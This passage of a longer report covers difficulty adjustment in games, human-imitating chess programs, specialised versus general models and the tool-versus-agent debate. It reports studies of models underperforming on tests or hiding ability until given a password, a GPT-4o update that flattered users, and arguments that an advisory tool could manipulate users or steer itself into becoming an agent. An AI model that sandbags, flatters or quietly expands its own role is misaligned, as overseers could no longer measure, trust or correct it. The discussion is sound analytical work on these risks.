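A fixed difficulty level will be wrong for many players from the start and for others once they improve. *Exploring Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Videogames* (Sepulveda, Besoain and Barriga, 2020) reviews methods that adjust the difficulty automatically to keep players from getting bored or overwhelmed. A typical system tracks measures such as deaths, remaining health or time spent on a level, compares them with a target and makes the next part easier or harder.

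Choosing the target is the hard part, because a program cannot measure enjoyment directly. *Predicting Game Engagement and Difficulty Using AI Players* (2021) uses the churn rate, the share of players who stop playing. The method has AI players try each level and predicts from their results how many people will pass it and how many will give up, so a designer can fix a bad level before release.

Xue and colleagues, researchers at the games company Electronic Arts, made engagement the quantity to maximise in a 2017 paper. They represented a game as a network of levels and attempts. After each attempt a player moves on to the next level, tries the same one again or quits. In simplified form, the expected number of attempts still to come, *V*, is

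*V*(now) = 1 + *P*(pass) × *V*(next level) + *P*(retry) × *V*(same level, one more failure).

Quitting adds nothing to *V*. The system picks the difficulty that makes *V* largest, which is not always the easiest setting, because a player who passes every level at the first attempt soon runs out of levels. The company used the method in several games, and the paper reports up to 9% more engagement with no significant effect on revenue. The 9% was the best result, and the company was studying its own products.

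More play isn't always better for the player. A player may keep trying a level out of irritation, and one who notices that the game adjusts its difficulty can lose on purpose to make it easier. The problem is more serious in teaching, because pupils may happily repeat exercises that no longer teach them anything. *Predicting Game Engagement and Difficulty Using AI Players* cites a study of an educational game in which lower difficulty went with higher engagement. A school buying such a game would need to measure learning as well. Sepulveda and colleagues mention keeping customers and earning money from them among the reasons for adjusting difficulty, and a publisher with those aims may choose a different target than the player would.

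### Programs trained to play like people of a given rating

The best answer so far to the complaint about inhuman errors is to train the program on human errors. McIlroy-Young and colleagues did this with Maia, which uses the same kind of neural network as AlphaZero but learns from people's games instead of self-play. They trained nine versions, one for each rating band from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million Lichess games each. Each version learned to predict the move that the human player made next.

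Maia also uses no search. Adding even a small search lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, since people playing quick games often choose moves that a little more calculation would have ruled out. Each version was most accurate for players near its own level. The version trained on 1100-rated players reached 50.8% and the one trained on 1900-rated players 52.9%, against a maximum of 46% for Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Maia also predicted blunders better than Leela did. A score a little above 50% is better than it sounds, because many positions offer several reasonable moves and two people with the same rating often choose differently.

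A program can predict moves well without being an even match, so Zhang and colleagues tested their program, Allie, in actual games. Allie is a language model trained on 91 million chess games instead of text. It predicts the next move, the time a person would spend on it and the final result. It also learned to resign, doing so in 86.4% of the positions where a person had resigned and almost never where the person had played on. This product needs pauses and mistakes like those of the player in Turing's paper.

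Allie uses its time prediction to decide how hard to search. It looks through more continuations where a person would stop to think and fewer where a person would move at once. Over several weeks, different versions of Allie and Maia played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The researchers estimated each program's playing strength against opponents of different ratings and compared it with those ratings. The average gap was 49 points for Allie with adaptive search and 146 for Maia. Under the Elo formula, the stronger player is expected to score about 57% with a 49-point gap and about 70% with a 146-point gap. The two programs differed most against experts, where Allie played at a level of 2528 and Maia at 2138 against opponents rated 2500.

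Players still complained that Allie blundered late in the game and sometimes thought for a long time when only one move made sense. They also knew they were playing a program, which may have influenced their opinions in either direction. The study therefore shows that Allie matched its opponents in strength, but not that people would mistake it for a human.

Prediction has continued to improve. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared several programs on the same 884,049 positions from human games. A model's size is the number of adjustable values, or parameters, in its network.

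| Program | Human moves matched | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (version nearest the player's rating) | 51.6% | 92 million |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI | 53.7% | 175 billion |
| Allie with adaptive search | 55.9% | 355 million |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | 79 million |

Monroe and colleagues also put the network design behind Maia-3 into Leela, where it added more than 100 Elo points and helped Leela beat Stockfish in major tournaments. The same design can therefore be used in a program that imitates amateurs or one that beats every human player, depending on the training. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) describes a more direct conversion, in which a trained Leela network was trained further on 256 million positions from human games. The resulting model can represent players rated from 400 to 2800.

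Imitating one particular person is harder. *Matilda* (2026) reports that earlier researchers raised Maia's accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points by adapting it to individual players, but they needed at least 5,000 games by each player. With about 1,000 games, the adapted model was often worse than the ordinary one. All these methods depend on a huge record of what people did at each skill level, and they work best for the fast games that make up most of that record. Few games besides chess, and few kinds of work, have a comparable record.

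### When the user wants full strength

Lichess uses a weakened version of Stockfish to play against visitors and a strong version to analyse their games afterwards. The same person may use both. He wants an opponent he can beat, but a deliberately inferior analysis of his mistakes would be useless to him.

Go players have learned from programs they cannot beat. Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman Go program to compare more than 5.8 million moves, made by professionals between 1950 and 2021, with the alternatives. The quality of human decisions improved markedly after such programs appeared. Players also departed from traditional moves more often, and the new moves tended to be better. Because the study compares periods, other changes in professional Go may have contributed to the improvement. The program used to rate the moves may also favour those that resemble what players learned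 from similar programs. Even so, players would have had much less to learn from a program limited to the level of a good professional.

Unbeatable systems discouraged some players. Lee Sedol, the champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2016, retired three years later and gave the existence of an unbeatable player as one reason. A weaker setting would not have helped him, because the unbeatable version would still have existed. Most people seem to mind less. McIlroy-Young and colleagues note that people played more than a billion games of chess online in 2019, long after computers had become better than every human player.

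In games, a weak program can be as much of a problem as a strong one. Johnson (2010), in *AI Fallibility And The Chick Parabola*, describes a pattern noticed by the games journalist Tom Chick, who would enjoy learning a complicated game and then lose interest once he discovered the computer could not play it. In Empire: Total War, the computer could not invade by sea. A player who knew this could leave his coasts undefended, which undermined the rest of the game's strategy. Johnson did not think giving the computer bonuses could fix such a problem. He preferred to change the game, as the designer of Rise of Nations did by having armies turn into boats at the shore.

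The makers of Galactic Civilizations II wanted a capable program first and a choice of levels second. According to *Fairness in computer AI*, a post on the game's forum, the sixth of its eight levels used the best algorithms with no bonuses or penalties and was meant to beat 95% of players. Most customers would choose an easier level, and the top two were for players who needed a harder opponent.

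Outside games, there is usually little reason to build a machine that people can beat. A patient gains nothing from a close contest between a doctor and a cancer detector. The hospital does have to choose how sensitive the detector should be, because a more sensitive setting misses fewer tumours but frightens more healthy people with false alarms. That choice depends on which errors are worse, but at any given rate of false alarms the hospital would want the detector to find as many cancers as possible.

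Teaching falls between the two. A practice partner should play near the pupil's level, but a program that explains the pupil's mistakes needs much more knowledge than the pupil has and should adapt only its explanations. The beatable-opponent argument therefore supports matching a system's performance to its user and purpose. It does not show that AI in general should stay below human ability. Setting that limit for reasons of safety or employment requires a separate argument.

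### What a lower setting leaves in place

Choosing a lower performance setting, even where it is right, does not make the system less capable. This is easy to see with a conventional chess engine, since anyone who can raise the skill level from 0 to 20 gets the full engine back. It is less clear with a neural network trained to imitate players of different strengths, because when the model plays like a beginner, its knowledge of stronger play might be inaccessible or just unused.

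In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) investigated this with Maia-2, a single network that takes the player's rating as an input. They collected more than a million positions in which the model blundered at its lowest rating setting but found the best move at higher ones. Only the rating setting differed between the blunder and the best move in each position.

They first looked for signs that the network had lost knowledge. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read 172 chess concepts from the network's internal activity, such as whether a particular piece was under threat. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed between the beginner and expert settings. So the network still represented the threat at the beginner setting, even though the move it chose ignored that threat.

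They then retrained only the final layer, which turns the model's internal activity into a choice of move and contains 8.2% of its parameters. On positions not used in training, the share of best moves in the lowest rating band rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The share was still 80.0% when they trained the layer only on the model's activity at its highest setting, so the layer had not simply memorised how to correct the beginner setting. In another test, they left the whole network unchanged and amplified internal features connected with the relevant concept. This raised the share to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified random features.

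Jiao and colleagues showed that a small change can recover much of the better play that a low setting hides, at least in positions that the model could already solve at a higher setting. They trained a separate final layer for each concept, and outside its own concept a retrained layer usually did worse than the original, so the experiment did not turn a weak player into a generally strong one. The concepts also describe the current board, not long-term plans.

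Training a model only on weak players' games seems to set a firmer limit, since its training data includes no expert play, but the model may still become better than those players. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained on human games outplayed the people in its training data when its users made it favour its most probable moves more strongly. One explanation is that different people make different mistakes, so the most common choice is often better than a typical player's. This does not mean that such a model has hidden champion-level skill.

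Jiao and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers got language models to underperform on tests, or to imitate a weaker model until someone supplied a password. They do not claim that a language model told to act like a novice works the same way as Maia-2, or that its weak answers would be deliberate concealment. But the experiments show that a regulator who tested only the weakened version of a system could badly underestimate it. A company that sells a weakened version of a strong model limits what its customers see, but only until someone changes the setting or retrains the model.

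## Choosing between a specialised model and a general one

A hospital that wants software to sort incoming letters by department can train a small model on its own letters, or pay for access to a general model and describe the job in a paragraph. If both meet the specification, the hospital has to ask which makes fewer mistakes and which is cheaper for the number of letters it receives. Some researchers think the answer is largely predictable because a specialised model should, in principle, be the better choice.

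### The argument from limited resources

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) defend this view in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. One of them, Yann LeCun, won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks. They argue that human intelligence seems general to us because we judge it by the tasks we evolved to do and cannot see our own blind spots. People find walking easy and chess hard, yet chess turned out to be much easier for computers. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best player in history, is bad at chess compared with a good program. A machine that matched people would therefore match one kind of specialist, and aiming for human-level AI would leave out useful tasks that people cannot do at all.

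They then argue that a developer has limited energy and computing power, so the more tasks a system must learn, the less is available for each. They find the same trade-off in biology, where an organism that improves in one niche often does worse in others. They predict that a system trained to fold both proteins and laundry will not fold proteins as well as a specialised one, unless it develops a specialised part internally.

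That exception makes the prediction hard to test. If a general model beats a specialist, a defender can say that the general model must have specialised internally. Developers of general models also have far more compute. By Aguirre's figures, given earlier, GPT-4 used about 100,000 times as much training compute as AlphaFold. A developer who divided that equally among a thousand subjects would still use a hundred times as much on each as DeepMind used on AlphaFold.

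Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to replace AGI as its goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to outperform people at any task they can do and can also learn useful tasks that they cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. By this report's definition, such a system is extremely general, because generality includes the tasks a system can quickly learn. The paper therefore supports specialised skills but gives no reason to stop short of human-level machines. It also does not define what makes a task useful, and anyone measuring the system's learning speed would face the same endless list of tasks that the paper criticises in other definitions.

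### Hassabis's objection

LeCun had already made this point about people on a podcast. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

Universal intelligence is the ability to act well in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Hassabis makes a weaker claim, that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. He says such a system could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also uses the chess example in the brain's favour, saying that Carlsen may not play perfectly, but it is amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at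 all.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain is close to a Turing machine, and argue that it would make little difference if it were. People have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from, and his opponents accept that people can learn an impressive range of things. They disagree mainly about whether "general" should describe what a system could learn without limits or what it can learn within them. A buyer has to work within limits, so a model that handles nearly all of the buyer's tasks is general enough, even if it handles almost none of the tasks that are mathematically possible.

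### What the "no free lunch" theorem says

Goldfeder and colleagues support their argument with a theorem from Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. It concerns search, which here means looking for the best item in a finite set by trying items one at a time. A problem *f* gives every item a score. An algorithm *a* looks at the scores it has seen so far and chooses an untried item. After *m* tries it has a sequence of scores, *d*. The theorem states that for any two algorithms *a*₁ and *a*₂

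Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂),

where *P* is the probability of obtaining that sequence and both sums run over every possible problem *f*. In words, all search algorithms do equally well when their results are averaged over all possible problems. This includes an algorithm that picks items at random. If a method beats random choice on some problems, it must do correspondingly worse than random choice on the rest.

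A small example shows why. Suppose a company wants to find a good site among three but has time to visit only two. Each site is either good or bad, so there are eight possible situations. Plan A always visits sites 1 and 2. Plan B visits site 1, then goes to site 2 if the first was good and to site 3 if it was bad. Plan A fails only when sites 1 and 2 are both bad, and Plan B fails only when sites 1 and 3 are both bad. Each plan therefore fails in two of the eight situations and finds a good site in the other six, and no other way of choosing two sites does better.

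The same holds for programs that learn from examples. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) states that, for any given level of error, every learning algorithm has that error in as many possible situations as any other.

### Why it proves less than people often claim

Goldfeder and colleagues are right that the theorem rules out an AI that is best at literally everything. It does not show that each practical problem needs its own specialised method, though people also cite it for that claim.

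Suppose sites 1 and 2 are on the same street and are always either both good or both bad. Only four of the eight situations are then possible. Plan A succeeds in two of them and plan B in three, because under plan A the first visit already reveals the quality of the second site. The two plans were equal before only because the average counted the four impossible situations equally with the others.

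McDermott (2019) states in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* that all algorithms perform equally on a set of problems if, and only if, shuffling the scores among the items always produces another problem in the set. The street example does not meet this condition, because moving a good score from site 3 to site 2 gives a situation that cannot occur. Researchers have shown that some common types of problem do not meet it either, including the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest tour through a list of cities.

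Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, asked how untypical real problems are. They used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Data with a pattern have a short program, while data without one can only be written out in full. If *x* is a random string of *n* bits, the probability that its complexity *K*(*x*) is at least *k* bits below *n* satisfies

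*P*(*K*(*x*) ≤ *n* − *k*) ≤ 2^(1 − *k*).

At most about one string in 524,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more, so almost every possible problem is noise from which nothing can be learned. These problems dominate the theorem's average. Real data are very different. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on tables and photographs and used them to compress the correct labels to well below the length random labels would need.

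The researchers also tested whether a single kind of network can exploit patterns from unrelated fields. They rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as clicks and airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks learned from the tables even though the data had no spatial layout to use, and the researchers could prove limits on the networks' error that accounted for most of their performance on new cases. GPT-3, an early general language model, strongly favoured simple number sequences over complicated ones, and so did untrained networks with random parameters.

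McDermott concludes that general-purpose algorithms may already be specialised in the only sense the theorem requires, because they suit the problems people want to solve. They don't also have to be specialised in a narrow domain such as proteins or invoices.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, warns against dismissing the theorem too quickly. He never claimed that all problems are equally likely, but knowing that some are more likely than others is not enough to choose an algorithm. An algorithm's expected performance is its average performance across problems, weighted by how likely each problem is, so someone has to show that the algorithm does well on the likely ones. The experiments by Goldblum and colleagues provide some of that evidence for neural networks. They support general learning methods but do not show that one trained model will do every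 job better than a specialised one.

In cross-validation, which Wolpert uses as an example, a researcher tries several methods on data held back from training and picks the one that does best. Picking the worst would succeed just as often across all possible problems, though no sensible researcher would do it. If the hospital tries both models on last year's letters and buys the better one, it likewise assumes without proof that next year's letters will be similar. That assumption is usually reasonable, and the theorem provides no better way to choose.

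### When learning one task helps or hurts another

What a model learns for one task can help it with another, which researchers call positive transfer. The argument from limited resources leaves this out, because it treats tasks only as competitors for a fixed budget. A model that sorts hospital letters, for example, needs to understand ordinary English, and it can learn most of that from text unrelated to hospitals. In negative transfer, training on a second task makes the model worse at the first. For example, a model trained to read dates on British invoices learns that 03/04 means 3 April. If American invoices, where 03/04 means 4 March, are added to its training data with nothing to tell it which are which, it becomes less reliable at reading the British dates.

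A short calculation shows how training produces both effects. Let *g*₁ and *g*₂ be the gradients of the two tasks, which are the directions in which a change to the model's parameters would increase each task's error fastest. Training on both tasks moves the parameters a small step *η* against the sum of the two. The error on the first task then changes by approximately

−*η*(‖*g*₁‖² + *g*₁ · *g*₂).

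The first term is the improvement from the task's own examples, and the second is the effect of the other task. If the gradients point in similar directions, *g*₁ · *g*₂ is positive and training on the second task speeds up learning of the first. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative, and the model gets worse at the first task when the second term outweighs the first.

Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of transfer but put more weight on the negative kind. They note that many large models send each input through only some of their parameters, which they take as a sign that specialisation is necessary. That may be right about how the models work inside, but it doesn't help the hospital decide, since the vendor sells such a model as a single general product. Conflicts like the one over dates also have simpler remedies than a separate model, such as telling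 the model which country the invoice came from.

### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power, chiefly search and learning, have in the long run beaten methods based on human knowledge of a field. Researchers kept building in what they knew about chess, speech or vision, which helped for a while, until others overtook them with simpler methods and more computation. This lesson seems to count against specialised models.

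Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Sutton but distinguish knowing about a field from specialising in it. They expect that as computing power grows, builders of protein-folding systems will need to know less about proteins, but the systems will still benefit from working only on proteins. AlphaZero fits this distinction well, since it learned chess without human chess knowledge, but DeepMind still trained a separate network for each game.

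Still, Sutton's lesson is a problem for anyone who pays for a specialised model. A company may spend a year training one on its own data, starting from the best methods available, and then find that a new general model does the job better. The general model's customers got that improvement without paying for a new project. A specialised model therefore needs to keep its lead long enough to repay its cost, and whether it does depends a great deal on the field.

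### Specialists and general models on the same tasks

Testing whether specialisation itself helps requires comparing models of the same size and training cost that differ only in breadth. Most published studies instead compare a specialised model with the strongest general model on the market. Their results are useful to buyers but provide little evidence of whether specialisation itself helps.

Specialised models have done best at predicting protein structure. DeepMind entered AlphaFold in the 2020 round of CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold typically placed a protein's backbone to within 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) Goldfeder and colleagues use AlphaFold as their main example, but the teams it beat had also built protein specialists,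 so its lead doesn't show that a general model would have done worse. DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and to small molecules such as drugs. It was more accurate than many tools made for just one of those jobs, which suggests that some extra breadth did no harm, at least within biology.

In finance, however, a general model outperformed a specialised one on some tasks. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, trained on text that was just over half financial. Later that year Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 several of the same tests. On multi-step questions about company reports, GPT-4 answered about 76% correctly and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people and companies, but a small model trained only for that job beat both. GPT-4 was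 newer and came from a company with a much larger budget, so its success doesn't show that the financial text was useless, though the reason for it would have mattered little to Bloomberg's customers.

In medicine, both specialised and general models have been tested on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination. Google trained Med-PaLM 2 further on medical material, and it scored 86.5%. In 2023, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reached 90.2% with GPT-4 without further medical training. Their software showed the model similar questions with worked answers, had it write out its reasoning, and chose the most common answer from several attempts with the options in different orders.

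Jeong and colleagues (2024) came closer to a fair test of the principle by comparing medical language models with the general models they were built from, so each pair had the same size and origin. With a few examples in the prompt, the extra medical training clearly improved results in 12% of cases, clearly worsened them in 38%, and made no clear difference in the rest.

By 2025, the better argument for specialised medical models was cost. Google reported that its MedGemma model, with 27 billion parameters, scored 87.7% on MedQA, within three points of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general model, at about a tenth of the running cost. All these results come from exam questions, which are a poor guide to how well a model would perform with patients.

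In mathematics, specialised models led general ones until 2025. DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 points out of 42 on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. That was one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. On the 2025 problems, a version of Google's general model Gemini scored 35 points, enough for gold. It read the problems in English and worked within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours per session. OpenAI claimed the same score for an experimental general model, whose answers former medallists marked for the company. ByteDance's specialised Seed-Prover scored 30 on the same problems.

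Google gave its model extra training in mathematical reasoning and a collection of good solutions to learn from, so it was not purely general. Specialised provers also keep one advantage, which is that they write proofs in a form that a small, trusted program can check line by line, whereas a proof in English needs an expert to read it. A company that needs to prove its software correct may value that more than five extra points.

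Chess engines have kept their lead more easily. In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google company that runs machine-learning contests, held a chess tournament for eight general language models. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0, and Carlsen guessed its rating at about 1200. Stockfish's highest skill level is at least 2,000 points stronger. Newer general models may well play better, but a general agent that can install software could win more easily by running Stockfish. Maia-3 also predicted human moves better than the far larger GPT-3.5 in the comparison by Monroe and colleagues.

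The specialised models that still outperform general ones mostly work on data that is hard to describe in ordinary text, such as atomic positions or chess moves, and have a precise measure of success. Those that lost their lead mostly answer questions in ordinary language, the task general models are trained on most. The hospital's letters are also in ordinary language, so it should probably not expect a specialised model to be more accurate, though one may be much cheaper to run.

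### Energy

Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2023), in *Power Hungry Processing*, measured how much energy models use to answer queries. They tested 88 models on ten kinds of task, running 1,000 queries per dataset ten times. Eight of these were general models from the Flan-T5 and BLOOMz families, which they tested on three tasks that specialised models also performed. All the experiments ran on the same type of hardware in one region, so carbon emissions are a fair guide to energy use.

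| Task | Specialist (grams of CO₂ per 1,000 queries) | General model (grams of CO₂ per 1,000 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 0.32 | 2.66 to 4.67 |
| Finding an answer in a passage, smaller general models | 0.70 | about 2.35 |
| Finding an answer in a science passage, most efficient specialists | 0.3 | 10 |
| Summarising | 4 to 10 | 20 to 30 |

A specialised model that judges whether a review is positive only has to choose between two categories. A general model writes the word "positive", which requires calculating a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The gap is smaller for summaries because both kinds of model have to write text. Luccioni and colleagues describe the general models as "orders of magnitude" more expensive, but the table's examples range from about 2 to 33 times, which is closer to one order of magnitude than several.

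The general models were also somewhat more accurate on average at classifying text, and the specialised models varied more in accuracy. A buyer who chose a specialised model only for its low energy use could get an inaccurate one.

These general models are now old and had at most 11 billion parameters. Google reported in August 2025 that typical text prompts to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 kilowatt-hours per 1,000. The specialised text classifiers in the study by Luccioni and colleagues averaged 0.002 kilowatt-hours per 1,000 queries, or 1/120 as much. The comparison is very rough, because Google's figure includes the energy used by idle machines and cooling, and most people ask Gemini for more than a one-word label. Google also said that its figure had fallen 33-fold in a year.

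Electricity costs will rarely determine a small buyer's choice. If the hospital handles a million letters a year, a difference of 0.238 kilowatt-hours per 1,000 letters adds up to 238 kilowatt-hours, which costs a few tens of dollars. With the same difference per query, a search engine that answers a billion queries a day would save 238,000 kilowatt-hours daily, or about 10 megawatts of continuous power. Luccioni and colleagues see no convincing case for using general generative models in well-defined tasks such as web search.

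### Small models inside agents

An agent may call a language model dozens of times to finish one job, and many of those calls are simple, such as extracting a date from an email or putting an address into the format that a booking system requires. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) objects to the usual practice of sending every call to one large general model, and outlines a way to convert existing agents to use small models. A team can record the calls its agent makes, group the similar ones, and fine-tune a small model for each large group.

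*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends using small models by default and large ones only for the hardest cases, such as long chains of reasoning or judgements that affect safety. It argues that agents often spend most of their time waiting for other software, so a large model's broad knowledge adds little. Both papers advocate a position, and their advice depends on recognising the hard cases in advance. If a small model misreads an unusual email and the error goes undetected, the agent will not call the large model.

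A small language model can still be general. It may be able to chat, translate and write code, though less well than a large one. It becomes a specialist when someone trains it for one job and measures it on that job.

### A break-even calculation

The financial choice comes down to whether a specialist's lower running cost repays the cost of building it. If *F* is the cost of building the specialist, *s* its cost per query and *g* the price per query of the general model, the specialist has paid for itself after

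*N* = *F* / (*g* − *s*)

queries. Suppose the specialist costs $200,000 to build and $0.0005 per query to run, while the general model costs $0.01 per query. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The saving is $0.0095 per query, so *N* is about 21 million. A hospital with a million letters a year would wait 21 years, but a bank with 50 million messages a year would recover its money in about five months.

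The answer changes quickly if the general model gets cheaper:

| Price of the general model per query | Queries needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $0.01 | 21 million |
| $0.005 | 44 million |
| $0.002 | 133 million |
| $0.001 | 400 million |
| $0.0005 or less | never |

At today's price, a company with 10 million queries a year would expect to recover its $200,000 in just over two years. But if the price of the general model halves each year while the specialist's running cost stays the same, the company saves $95,000 in the first year, $45,000 in the second and $20,000 in the third. By the end of the fifth year it has saved a total of $168,750. The general model becomes cheaper in the sixth year, so the company never recovers the full $200,000.

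Falling prices for general models can also help the specialised model. A team can use a general model to label its training examples, which used to be one of the most expensive parts of the work. If that reduced the cost of building the specialised model from $200,000 to $20,000, the break-even point at the original price would fall to 2.1 million queries. The price per query may also fall more slowly than a general model's advertised price, because many newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for that text too.

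Mistakes can matter more than either price. If the specialist makes one more error per thousand queries than the general model, and each error costs $5 to fix, its average cost per query rises by $0.005. At the original prices, this raises the break-even point from 21 million to 44 million queries. If the general model makes the extra error instead, the break-even point falls to about 14 million.

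Buyers rarely know in advance how many queries a new task will involve or what the error rates will be. It therefore often makes sense to start with a general model, even when a specialised one would be cheaper in the long run, because the buyer can measure query volume and error rates over a few months of use. The buyer can then build a specialised model if the volume is high and the task has stopped changing.

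## Deciding whether the system should advise or act

Whichever model a buyer chooses, someone has to decide whether it should only give answers or also act on them. Software that sorts a hospital's letters can work as a tool, which suggests a department for each letter and waits for a clerk to approve it, or as an agent, which forwards each letter without approval. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for building tools, even when the machine is far more capable than a person.

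### Google Maps as a model for powerful AI

Staff at the Singularity Institute, a charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected that someone would build a machine much more intelligent than people, and that the machine would reshape the world to suit whatever goal it had. They wanted to work out how to give it a goal that people could live with. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, objected that they had neglected the possibility of a machine with no goal to reshape the world around.

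His model was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance, likely traffic and so on, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. Karnofsky wrote that the program was far better than he was at planning routes but had no reason to trick him, since it was not trying to bring anything about. He described the difference between a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions:

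| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Step 1** | Calculate which action would maximise a chosen quantity, given the existing data | The same |
| **Step 2** | Show the user that action, its likely results and other good options | Carry out the action |

If programmers can separate working out an answer from acting on it, they can choose whether the system advises or acts. Watson, IBM's quiz program, answered aloud when it played on television, but it could just as easily have listed its best answers with a score for each.

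Karnofsky had worked out the idea a year earlier in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) includes a sketch of the program in code. The program goes through the possible actions, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed set of data, scores the outcomes by what the user asked for, and reports the best action. Karnofsky thought only the prediction step needed to be better than anything people or computers could already do.

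He considered the tool safer because people could correct it before anything happened. They could read its plan, test its predictions and try again. He put the chance of disaster with an agent above 90%, even if experts had carefully designed its goal and checked the design, because a small mistake in the goal or in the machine's picture of the world could be fatal. He also thought tools were the default. Practically all existing software could run as a tool, and he suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence itself consists of listing possible actions and scoring them before carrying any out.

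Karnofsky answered several objections. If a tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting them, and people could review such requests less closely as they proved reliable. If it was good enough to improve its own code, it could do so for a fixed number of rounds and produce a better tool. He accepted that reckless people might build agents to gain power, but he expected them to ignore any theory of safe goals as well, so he saw security as the remedy. He also told Tallinn that a tool would be enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted.

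### What a display can leave out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied in 2012 that "show the user the plan" is harder to program than to say. A route is easy to display as a line on a map. But if a machine recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure a cancer, nobody can tell by looking at the sequence whether the protein will fold as predicted. Similarly, a full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue chose a move would have been an enormous tree of positions.

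The tool therefore has to select what to tell the user, and its programmers have to specify how it selects. If it picks the explanation that users rate highest, it is choosing words for their effect on people, which is a way of acting on the world. A forecasting system scored on accuracy has a similar flaw. It could predict that a bank will fail, cause customers to withdraw their money, and receive a high score when the withdrawals make the bank fail.

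Whether this objection applies depends on how the developer trains the adviser. It applies to chatbots, because their developers train them partly on people's ratings, but not to a route planner, which doesn't take account of how the driver will feel about the route. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and traced the fault partly to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Taking away the chatbot's ability to act would not have fixed the fault, which lay entirely in what it wrote.

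Yudkowsky also denied that software is by default a tool that leaves the decision to a person. A computer rearranges its memory without the user's permission, and a car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's. People overlook such programs because they never see them. He was right that they are common, but his examples also show that much software acts alone without endangering anyone.

He saw some value in distinguishing tools from agents, but he expected a safe tool to require much the same expertise as a safe agent. One commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* made the same case, saying that tools might be somewhat safer but that the mathematics would be hardly any easier to get right.

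### When the best plan is an agent

Stuart Armstrong, who researched AI risk at Oxford, raised a different problem in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the tool itself, which is clever and fast, so Armstrong argued that for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent that pursues that goal. This step need not be explicit in the plan. It might be a side effect of something complicated, or the plan might lead people to consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends.

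Some readers thought the danger would disappear if the instruction had a clear end. One pointed out that Google Maps does not give the route to Timbuktu when asked the way to Tunbridge Wells. A reply in the same discussion was that telling the system to suggest a plan and then stop does not limit what the plan contains.

Armstrong's argument works only if the tool can recommend changes to its own role, and only if its owner fails to notice or doesn't mind. Google Maps can't do this because it recommends only routes, but a general model can. If the owner of a small shop asks a chatbot how to deal with 200 emails a day, a sensible answer is to connect a chatbot to the mailbox. The model needs no hidden motive to give that answer, and the owner may follow it knowing what it involves. The more alarming version, in which the tool conceals the plan's purpose, also requires training to have given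 the tool an aim beyond answering the question. Karnofsky's definition of a tool rules out such an aim, but a developer still has to find out whether a trained network meets the definition.

People were turning tools into agents long before language models. A system administrator in the discussion of Karnofsky's post said he routinely wrote programs that answered a question, then let them act with as little human input as possible once they were reliable. Learning to do this without causing damage took him long experience and many errors, and he still got surprises.

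### People stop checking good advice

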